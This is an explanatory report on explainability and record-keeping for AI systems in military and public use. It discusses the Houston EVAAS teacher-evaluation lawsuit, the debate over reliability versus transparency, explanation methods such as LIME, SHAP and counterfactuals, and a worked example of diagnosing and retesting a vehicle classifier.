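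Technicians may be tempted to retrain a neural network on newer data without first diagnosing the fault. This is riskier than replacing a worn part with an identical new one. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that every retraining changes a model's performance, by a little or a lot, and that developers generally can't predict which. Retraining could therefore leave the original fault in place and add another. If the fault is in the camera, for example, the technicians will have changed a model that was working.

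For this reason, the guidebook suggests keeping diagnostic instruments in AI systems after they enter service. Developers often use such instruments while building a system and then remove them, because they add weight, consume power and need cooling.

A fault may also lie in several places at once. The guidebook discusses two accidents involving Cruise self-driving cars, one that dragged a pedestrian and another that hit an articulated bus. The analysis it cites found failures in oversight, design, maintenance and testing. For example, nobody had updated the road maps to show the correct number of lanes, which a technician who looked only at the neural network would have missed.

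### Decisions that nobody can defend

A system's good average performance doesn't justify each of its decisions. A commander may have to account for a particular strike, and a public employer that dismisses someone may have to give that person a fair chance to show that the decision was a mistake. A federal court in Texas considered the employer's obligation in 2017.

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District judged its teachers partly by a statistical model called EVAAS, licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average. Dividing the difference by its margin of statistical uncertainty produced an index, and a value below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep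 no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reported. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how little anyone outside SAS could check. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district. The district didn't audit the scores, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would.

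Mistakes were also hard to correct. Each teacher's score depended on the scores of others, so the district said that correcting one would mean paying SAS to repeat the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' results. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not test them for themselves.

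The judge refused the district's request to dismiss the teachers' claim that it had denied them a fair procedure. He wrote that if a public body's policy depends on secret algorithms that are incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the algorithms stay secret. He therefore didn't think SAS should have to publish its software.

The district won on all the other claims. The judge accepted that the scores were a rational way to pursue better teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed there was "pretty good evidence" that a score correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. So the scores may have been informative about teachers in general, even though the district could not show that any particular score was correct. An assessor who measured only the correlation would have missed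 the weakness that made the system fail.

The district settled the case in October 2017, before a final judgment, having already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), it agreed to stop using the scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The ruling also concerns secrecy, which is a different problem from the opacity of neural networks. Access to the code and data would have let the teachers' expert check the calculation. With a neural network, the same access would let an expert reproduce an output, but it wouldn't give the person affected a reason they could dispute.

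### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

Several philosophers argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it has proved reliable, because careful trials are a better guide than a plausible story about mechanisms. Their best precedent is medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Surgeons also long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

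Insisting on explanations also has a drawback if the readable model is less accurate. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have a disease, and an opaque model finds 90 of them while a readable one finds 85. Choosing the readable model means missing five more patients.

Defenders of this position read the pneumonia case differently. The networks estimated a patient's risk of dying under normal hospital care, and for that purpose their low figure for asthma patients was correct. The mistake would have been to use the estimate to decide who needed that care. Defenders would therefore test a model on the exact decision it will support and forbid other uses. Caruana partly agrees. The slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the original model as correct for actuarial use, such as health insurance, but in need of repair before anyone uses it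 to decide on treatment.

This is good advice, but the pneumonia researchers couldn't have followed it completely. To test the networks on the decision itself, they would have had to send some high-risk patients home and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues argue that changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical. Military testers face a similar limit, since they can't stage a real war to test a targeting system. Somebody also had to notice that the records didn't show what the hospitals needed to know, and in this case the readable rule revealed the problem.

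Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the most developed version of the argument from reliability, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in trusting an algorithm's chemotherapy dose if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can gather evidence of this by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that the results don't depend on some artefact of the model, looking at its record of successes and failures, and drawing on expert judgement.

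They also argue that explanation tools only move the problem to a second program, which people need a reason to believe and which may be just as opaque as the first. An attractive heat map might persuade a doctor that she understands the algorithm when she doesn't.

This warning about post-hoc explanations is fair, but it doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. The pneumonia researchers could read the weight that logistic regression gave to asthma directly, without a second program. Even for post-hoc tools, the argument is weaker than it seems, because if a good record justifies trust in an opaque medical algorithm, it should also justify trust in an opaque explanation tool that has passed suitable tests.

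Durán and Jongsma themselves would add transparency to their list of evidence for reliability. At one point they call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that more transparency is not always necessary. They also accept that reliability can vary from place to place, giving the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, in a New York hospital and a Copenhagen one. This matters for operational assessment because a good record, such as the classifier's 95 per cent in trials, is evidence about the conditions in which the system achieved it and may not hold in others.

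They also limit their claim to belief. A reliable algorithm, they say, can justify a doctor in believing its result, but not automatically in acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. A doctor might want to know, for instance, whether the algorithm raised the alarm because of a fast heart rate that another drug already explains, and the algorithm's overall reliability can't show that.

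Durán and Jongsma reply to worries about responsibility by pointing out that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because engineers do understand the scanners and can usually trace a distorted image to its cause. There may be nobody who can do the same for a large neural network.

People usually want explanations so that they can detect unfair treatment, predict failures or assign responsibility, and they can often do these things without one. For example, an auditor can find out whether a hiring system treats women worse than men by comparing its error rates for the two groups, without knowing how it works. An assessor should therefore ask what an explanation is for before demanding one. But a group's error rate is a poor substitute for an explanation when a person needs to contest a decision, as with the Houston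 teachers, who needed to know whether their own scores were correct.

### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (July 2026) applies the case against transparency to the armed forces. Wood proposes that soldiers who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers rather than users, much like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog handler can't fully explain why the dog behaves as it does, but develops a feel for when it may misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of trust comes from familiarity, and that people have never needed to see into one another's minds to trust each other.

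Under the proposal, handlers would be involved at each stage of a system's life. They would be present while developers train the system, to see the data and the mistakes, and would try to trick or break it themselves. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were suitable, halt a strike if it seemed too dangerous, and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

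Much of this would help in the terrain example. A handler who had spent a week trying to fool the classifier would probably have tried it in a forest. Testers could measure the benefit under the Pentagon manual's item on how well users can predict a system's behavior.

Wood discusses several limits of the comparison with dogs. One AI system may run on many platforms, so a single fault can spread in a way that a frightened dog's mistake can't. AI also fails for reasons that have no equivalent in dogs, such as electronic warfare or training data that an enemy has poisoned. Soldiers may also become too fond of their machines. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (about 50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

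Wood raises a more serious difficulty in a footnote. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but they aren't always as good at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity can therefore increase trust without improving prediction, which is dangerous for a crew with a weapon. Handlers also need to find out whether the system was right in order to develop sound instincts about it, and in combat they may never find out. Software updates add to the problem. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but retraining a classifier can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones overnight, so the handler's instincts may no longer apply.

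Making the handler responsible settles who must answer for a strike, but that solves only part of the problem of justification. If the handler can tell an inquiry only that the system seemed to be behaving normally, the inquiry will learn very little.

Wood accepts that explanations might help a handler who already knows a system well to predict its behavior, but they might also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. Wood thinks only experiments with real teams can decide between these possibilities. The article also gives a reason to be careful with the word "reliable". A system could find and hit enemy vehicles every time, and so score perfectly on a test of how often it hits its targets, while taking no account of nearby civilians.

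Reliability seems to be enough when the tests closely match the conditions of use, errors come to light quickly, and nobody has a right to the reasons for an individual decision. A program that sorts a warehouse's spare parts might well meet all three conditions. Weapons, medical triage and dismissals usually fail at least one, and often all three.

### What explanation adds in the terrain example

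Testers could have found the boundary between open terrain and forest without any explanation by scoring the forest photographs separately. In a trial of 1,000 photographs, 100 would show forest, and about 32 wrong labels among them would be hard to overlook. Operators could then follow an instruction to pass forest photographs to an analyst, which would produce the whole gain from 80 to 90 per cent. The Air Force's testers likewise discovered their program's weakness by trying another sensor.

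But testers can sort their results only by conditions they have thought of, and there are too many combinations to try them all. If terrain, season, time of day, camera angle and weather can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, and testers would need more than 100,000 photographs to have 100 of each. An explanation can help testers choose which conditions to check. If a feature attribution keeps highlighting the ground beside the vehicles, testers have a reason to sort the results by type of ground, which they may not have thought of doing.

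Explanation may also help show how far the boundary extends. The classifier could be failing in forest because branches hide parts of the vehicles, or because the training photographs contained few dark green backgrounds. Either cause could produce the same 68 per cent. If branches are the problem, the classifier should also perform poorly on vehicles under camouflage nets or half behind a wall, but should recognise a fully visible tank in front of a hedge. If the background is the problem, it should perform poorly on the tank in front of the hedge and better on the vehicle behind the wall. The instruction about forests would be little use to a unit that had moved to a town, but knowing the cause would still help. Developers would also know which photographs to collect before retraining.

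An explanation that named the wrong cause could lead operators to trust the classifier when it is likely to be wrong. If they believed that dark backgrounds caused the errors, when the real cause was branches hiding part of the vehicle, they would trust it with a half-hidden vehicle in a street. Testers should therefore check the explanation. Fifty photographs of half-hidden vehicles against pale walls and fifty of fully visible ones in front of hedges would probably be enough to tell the two causes apart.

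## How are explanations of a model's decisions produced?

Testers who want to know why the classifier labelled a harvester "armoured carrier" can choose among six families of methods. Five are post-hoc, and the sixth replaces the opaque model with one that people can read directly. The methods compute different things, so their explanations of the same label can look very different even when each is computed correctly. Correct computation also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model.

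The methods also need different kinds of access, which matters if a vendor withholds the weights or the training data.

| Method | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly? | The model's weights |
| LIME | Which parts of this input raise or lower the score? | Permission to run the model on altered inputs |
| Shapley values | How much does each feature add to the score, compared with a typical case? | The same, plus a sample of typical cases |
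| Counterfactual | What small change would have produced a different output? | Permission to run the model; the weights make the search faster |
| Training examples | Which examples resemble this case, or affected its output most? | The training data and usually the weights |
| Readable model | What rule does the model apply to every input? | The model itself |

### Saliency maps

In the formula for a lorry's fuel consumption, the slope for load is 0.8 whatever the lorry carries. A neural network has a slope for every pixel in an image, but that slope depends on the rest of the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the slopes for one image at a time and displayed them as a picture.

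The tool runs the network on the photograph and selects a label, usually the one with the highest score. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for each pixel, how much the label's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It keeps only the size of each change, not its direction. The user sees the results as a map in which the pixels that affect the score most are brightest. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network, so it is fast enough to run alongside the classifier.

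A saliency map shows where small changes would matter, but not what the network detected there. A bright area over a vehicle's tracks could reflect their shape, their colour or the mud on them. Simonyan and colleagues also noted that a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so to locate whole objects they had to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

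Slopes can also mislead when a score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so a saliency map would leave the input dark, even though the score would be 0 if the input were 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as an all-black image, changes it in small steps into the real photograph, and averages the slopes at each step. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the steps and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input, which is 2, gives 1, the full rise in the score. With many pixels, the contributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. The method needs about 20 to 300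 runs of the network.

The choice of baseline affects the result. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the photograph always scores zero, so if the baseline is a black image, a completely black tyre scores zero even if the network relies on tyres to recognise lorries.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the weights. It changes the input many times and watches what happens to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier. For a photograph, it works as follows:

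1. The tool divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the score for the label it is explaining.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results, with one number for each patch and a limit on how many patches the formula can use.

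The user sees the patches that raised the score most, with the rest of the picture in grey. For other kinds of data, the output may be a short list. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' illustrations, a doctor sees that sneezing and a headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Most of the time needed to produce an explanation is spent running the model. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Computers have become faster since then, but each explanation still needs thousands of runs. If each run takes ten milliseconds, 5,000 consecutive runs take 50 seconds. A tester could wait that long, but it would be too slow for a drone operator who has ten seconds to decide.

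Ribeiro and colleagues show how a tester could use the results. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the held-back posts correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples and, by coincidence, 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

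LIME can only describe the model in terms of the parts it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches would not reveal this rule, because the tone covers the whole picture. The linear formula may also fit badly if the score depends on a combination of parts, although LIME can measure the fit and report it to the user. *TRACE* (2026) points out that LIME may also give noticeably different explanations of the same prediction on different runs, because it chooses the altered copies at random.

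The Department of Defense guidebook adds that LIME works best on models with a continuous numerical output. LIME is therefore less useful when a vendor supplies labels without scores.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the rise in the score among the features of the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) developed this idea into a set of methods called SHAP.

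Suppose a simpler vehicle classifier uses only two features, wheels and size, and gives the label "lorry" a score between 0 and 1. For a certain vehicle, the score is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only the wheels known, 0.30 with only the size known and 0.90 with both. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Wheels add | Size adds |
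|---|---|---|
| Wheels, then size | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Size, then wheels | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The wheels receive 0.45 and the size 0.35. Together they make up the whole rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

For any number of features, the Shapley value φ of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

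Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's score when it is given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to that score. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half, so the wheels get ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.45.

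Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a contribution and add these up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value of 0.10 plus the contributions must equal the model's output. A missing feature must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its contribution must not fall.

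Shapley values that meet these conditions still don't fully describe the model. In the example, the wheels alone add 0.30 and the size alone adds 0.20, but the two together add 0.80. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination, and the method splits it equally between the two features. A different classifier, with scores of 0.55 for wheels alone and 0.45 for size alone, would have the same Shapley values. If mud hid the wheels, the first classifier's score would fall to 0.30 and the second's to 0.45, a difference that an operator could not predict from the explanation.

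### Retraining the model or leaving it alone

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst needs some way to obtain a score based on only some features, such as size alone. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a method in which developers train a separate model on every possible selection of features, then average how much the prediction changes when they add the feature in question. Ten features require 1,024 models, and 20 require more than a million.

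SHAP tools usually leave the trained model unchanged. To find the score for "size only", the tool keeps this vehicle's size, takes the wheels from other vehicles in a sample, runs the model on each combination and averages the scores. The starting value of 0.10 is then the average score for the whole sample.

The usual version and the retraining version can give very different results. Suppose every vehicle with wheels in the training data also has a windscreen, and the model in service uses only the wheels. The usual version would give all the credit to the wheels. The retraining version would divide it equally between the wheels and the windscreen, because a model retrained without the wheels could learn to use the windscreen and do just as well. Retraining therefore shows how much information a feature adds to the data, while the usual version shows how one finished model responds to that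 feature. An assessor normally needs the usual version, because mud on the wheels would make this model fail even if another model could have used the windscreen.

Filling in values can create vehicles that don't exist, such as one with a motorcycle's wheels and a tank's size, because the usual calculation treats the features as independent. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort the results.

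Even without retraining, an exact calculation has to cover every combination of features, so tools rely on sampling. The computation is especially heavy when the features are pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that going through the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 image in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model, so tools often use patches of pixels instead.

One widely used shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is a form of LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting step produces Shapley values if the tool weights the altered inputs by a particular formula. Other weights give different results. Suppose the tool gives a weight of 1 to the complete vehicle, 0.5 to each version missing one feature, and 0.25 to the version missing both. The best-fitting linear formula for the same four scores then gives the wheels 0.50 and the size 0.40, which add up to 0.90 rather than the actual rise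 of 0.80.

Mathematically sound methods can disagree too. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two inputs. The first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase in the score to the first input, because it is the smaller one throughout. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the score would have stayed at 0 if either input had stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. An assessor who compares two attributions therefore needs to know which method produced each.

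### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

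To find a counterfactual, the tool searches for an altered input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output, f(x′), is from the desired output, y′. The second part measures the distance between the altered input, x′, and the original, x. The tool gradually raises λ, the weight given to reaching the desired output, until the output is close enough. The search may take many runs, and if the tool can compute gradients, it uses them to speed up the search.

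Counterfactual explanations depend on how the tool measures the distance between the original input and the altered one. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a simple distance measure, it suggested that one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, far outside the normal range. They then divided the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies, and added up the results. The new measure produced plausible explanations that usually changed only one or two features.

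According to one of these explanations, the network would have predicted an average grade for a black student with an exam score of 28 if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students mentioned only the exam score, although the same network had produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that, although a counterfactual can show that a feature matters, features it leaves out may also matter.

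A person may also be unable to make the change that a counterfactual explanation describes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists actionability, a restriction to features that can change, among the properties researchers want from these explanations, but notes that the tool may then have no explanation to offer. Wachter and colleagues suggest providing several different counterfactuals so that at least one is useful.

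Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for photographs, because the smallest change that alters a network's label is often too small for a person to see. The label could change from "armoured carrier" to "lorry" without the operator seeing any difference between the images. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) therefore require the new image to be realistic as well as close to the original. Like several earlier methods, theirs makes the changes with an image generator, so the user can compare the two images side by side. One earlier method needs about 1,800 generation steps for each counterfactual, while theirs needs one pass through the generator's sequence of steps.

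### Explanations from the training data

Some methods explain an output by retrieving training examples. The easiest way is to find the ones most similar to the new input. If the input is a photograph, for example, the tool runs each training image through the network and stores the list of numbers that one layer produces. It does the same for the new photograph and shows the user the training images whose lists are closest to the photograph's. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, notes that fast approximate searches make this practical even for large collections.

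If the operator saw the training images closest to the harvester and none of them showed a farm machine, the operator would have good reason to doubt the label. But the images would not show which part of the harvester led to the label. The unit would also need a copy of the training images, which may be secret or belong to the vendor.

Similarity does not establish that an example affected the output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, look for the training examples that did, by estimating how the model's error on a new input would change if a given example had been absent from training. To find this out directly, developers would have to retrain the model once for every example. Koh and Liang use an approximation:

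change in error ≈ (1/n) × g(new) · H⁻¹ g(example)

Here n is the number of training examples, and each g lists how fast the error on one input changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. Removing one example can move the weights a long way if the error is nearly flat there, but has little effect if it curves steeply, because the other examples then hold the weights in place.

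Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. For one misclassified digit, they removed each of the 500 most influential training examples in turn, retraining the model each time. The resulting changes closely matched the estimates. They also found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two images were very different as inputs to the model. A search for similar images would have missed this effect. The calculation takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the number of training examples and weights.

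In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), influence functions often returned unusual or mislabelled images, while a method that compared the gradients for two images returned similar-looking ones. The two methods suit different users, because mislabelled images help developers correct the training data but would probably confuse an operator.

### Models that people can read

Readable models don't need a separately computed explanation. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models whose designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it simple enough for people to follow.

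A rule list is a series of conditions that the model checks in order. One for vehicles might be: if it has a turret, label it a tank; otherwise, if it has tracks, label it an armoured carrier; otherwise, label it a lorry. An operator can learn this in a minute and predict that the model will label a wheeled harvester a lorry. A tester can check each rule separately.

An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A simple one might start at 0.10, then add 0.45 if the vehicle has wheels and 0.35 if it is large. These numbers match the earlier Shapley values, but here they describe the model completely, because a large size adds 0.35 whether or not the vehicle has wheels. For a feature with many possible values, such as length, the user sees a graph of the contribution at each value. The newer model that revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is also additive.

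Readable models take very little compute to run but more work to design, and they stop being readable if they grow too large. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. Moshkovitz and colleagues favour readable models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build one that can do what a large language model does.

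With photographs, the system also has to detect whether the picture shows a turret. Concept bottleneck models, which Oueslati and colleagues build into their image generator, do this with a network that estimates human-chosen concepts, such as "turret" and "tracks". A second stage then predicts the label from those concepts. If the network wrongly detects tracks, the operator can correct the entry and see whether the label changes. Developers usually have to mark the concepts in the training images, and the network that detects them is still opaque.

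Reading a model reveals its rule but, as with the asthma rule, not whether the rule makes sense.

### What people use now

Feature attribution is the most common choice in recent surveys. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, about 70 per cent of them academics. Asked about a recent project, they reported using:

- feature attribution: 24
- explanations based on concepts: 10
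- counterfactuals: 9
- explanations written by language models: 8
- analysis of a network's internal activity: 4
- attribution to training data: 3

Respondents could name more than one method, and nine also used readable models. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

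Studies of particular fields have found similar results. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), SHAP was the most common method, appearing in 17 papers, followed by Grad-CAM in seven. Grad-CAM is related to the saliency map but highlights larger regions of an image. The experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), who work on text-analysis software, had all used SHAP, LIME or both.

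These surveys provide little evidence about defence. None of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' main group worked for a government agency. Nine other respondents used only readable models, and one of those nine worked for a government agency.

Most of these methods explain one output at a time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for concentrating on outputs and neglecting the data and the training process. Other common tools describe a model as a whole, and *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes two of them among its five widely used methods. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling one feature's values among the test cases.

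## How do explanations and records help the people who maintain a system?

When a system fails, maintainers have to find the cause, remove it and check that the repair hasn't created another fault. Explanation methods can help them find the cause, but only if somebody has kept the input the system failed on and the version of the model that processed it.

### One fault, from field report to repair

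Suppose a unit reports in October that the vehicle classifier has labelled several lorries on farm tracks as tanks. The technicians begin with the runtime log, which the system writes while it is in use. For one of the lorries, the log contains the photograph, the time, the camera settings, the model version and the raw scores: 3.0 for tank, 2.0 for lorry and 1.0 for armoured carrier. The screen would have shown "tank, 67%". The technicians also read the model card, in case the developers already know about the problem, but it doesn't mention farm tracks.

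Next, they replay the case by running the stored photograph through the same version of the model in the workshop. If the scores came out differently, the model would probably not be at fault, and the technicians would look at the drone's computer or the software that resizes images for the model. The replay only works if the log contains the photograph as it left the camera. If the log contains a badly resized copy, the replay will reproduce the wrong scores and the technicians will blame the model. Here the log has the original and the scores match. A version from before the last update, in August, makes the same mistake, so the update didn't cause it.

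A few wrong labels don't establish drift, because even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate makes some mistakes. The technicians therefore ask analysts to label 100 photographs chosen at random from October's log, and find that the classifier got 12 wrong. If it were still 95 per cent accurate, as in its trials, fewer than one such sample in 200 would contain 12 or more errors. Software can also check for drift by comparing recent images with the training images or counting how often each label appears. These checks don't need analysts, but they can't measure accuracy. A rise in "tank" labels could mean that the classifier is failing or that more tanks have arrived.

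The Department of Defense guidebook argues that developers can reduce drift more easily when they can see how a model reaches its decisions, because they can then work out what is causing the drift. The technicians compute feature attributions for the mislabelled lorries and for lorries that the classifier labelled correctly in the same week. The cab and cargo bed stand out in the correctly labelled lorries, while the ground around the wheels stands out in the mislabelled ones.

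This suggests that mud is causing the errors, but the technicians still have to test it. They replace the mud with tarmac in the mislabelled photographs, and add mud under the lorries that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier now gets the first group right and the second group wrong, which confirms the cause. The guidebook calls this approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output for an image, because testers may still know how a particular change should affect the output. For example, changing the ground under a vehicle should never change its label.

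The data card then shows where the fault came from. Photographers took most of the tank pictures on a muddy exercise area and most of the lorry pictures in a paved depot. The technicians find mud in 1,900 of the 2,000 tank pictures and only 100 of the 2,000 lorry pictures. A model using only the ground would have labelled 95 per cent of these pictures correctly.

The developers add pictures of lorries on mud and tanks on tarmac, then retrain the model. Because retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably, the technicians compare the old and new versions photograph by photograph. On 1,000 test photographs, the old version gets 950 right and the new one 955. That gain of five could consist of 30 corrected errors and 25 new ones. If most of the new errors involve armoured carriers in snow, the new version will serve the unit worse in winter than the old one would have. *Early and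 Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation on the guidebook, lists this kind of regression testing, along with monitoring, as necessary to keep AI systems working in the field.

| Step | Records needed | What the technicians lose without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the case | Runtime log | Everything except the crew's memory of the screen |
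| Replay it | Version history, with the stored models and image-processing software | The ability to separate a fault in the model from one in the equipment |
| Check for drift | Several weeks of logs, trial results and the data card | The ability to tell a few unlucky errors from a general decline |
| Compare attributions | Logged cases that the model got right | A normal pattern to compare with the faulty one |
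| Trace the training data | Data card and the training images | The reason for the fault, and so a guide to which new pictures to collect |
| Retest | The old version and its result on each test image | The ability to see new errors behind an unchanged average |

### What the cards can and can't do

Under the Department of Defense guidebook, a model card should list the model's known problems. Testers should be able to use the data card to connect features of the training data with the model's outputs, as the technicians did with the mud.

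The guidebook also says that a well-written model card should be sufficient to trace performance from the system's requirements to its output. This seems optimistic for fault-finding, because a card can list only known problems, and this one did not include the lorries on farm tracks. The card is more useful after the repair, if the developers add the fault and the conditions that triggered it. The next team to see a suspicious "tank" can then quickly check whether it is the same problem.

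The guidebook notes that most machine-learning models don't come with traceability, so it recommends a testing strategy that covers how the developers built the model, where the training data came from, which instruments will record the model's behaviour and which explanation methods the testers intend to use. The contract has to cover the diagnostic data as well as the model. Vendors may be especially reluctant to share synthetic data, which they generate by computer to supplement real examples, because they regard it as valuable intellectual property. The guidebook warns that testing takes longer without this data. A maintainer may also be able to trace a fault to mud from the attribution maps but have no way to find out how the mud got there.

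### Flight recorders for models

The runtime log in the example exists only if the designers left room for it. Part of the guidebook's case for keeping diagnostic instruments in service is a comparison with cars and airliners. Modern cars monitor their engines continuously, and technicians read the results through a permanent data port. Airliners record system data and cockpit sound for use after an accident. In both industries, the recordings proved valuable enough for designers to set aside space, power and weight for them.

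An AI system could similarly record its inputs, its outputs and sometimes its internal activity. It could store these records on board, as a flight recorder does, transmit them during operation, or make them available only to testers with the right equipment. The guidebook notes that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, manufacturers are already expected to learn from problems in the field. To diagnose those problems, they would need a lot of information about the system's state at the time. The case for keeping records is stronger for AI than for most components because retraining changes models so often, whereas an engine stays much the same from one month to the next.

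The instruments add weight, use power and need cooling, but Jordan and Sparrow consider the information very valuable throughout deployment. The burden depends on what the system records. A colour photograph of 20 million pixels is 60 megabytes before compression, so a drone that stored one every second would produce 216 gigabytes an hour. The classifier's three raw scores for each photograph would take up less than a tenth of a megabyte over the same hour.

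Designers may therefore decide to keep all the scores but only some of the pictures. Keeping only the pictures with low confidence scores would lose the confident mistakes, like those of the Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time when its reported confidence was 90 per cent. It would be better to store the last hour of pictures temporarily, so the crew can save them when something looks wrong, and to keep a small random sample for drift checks.

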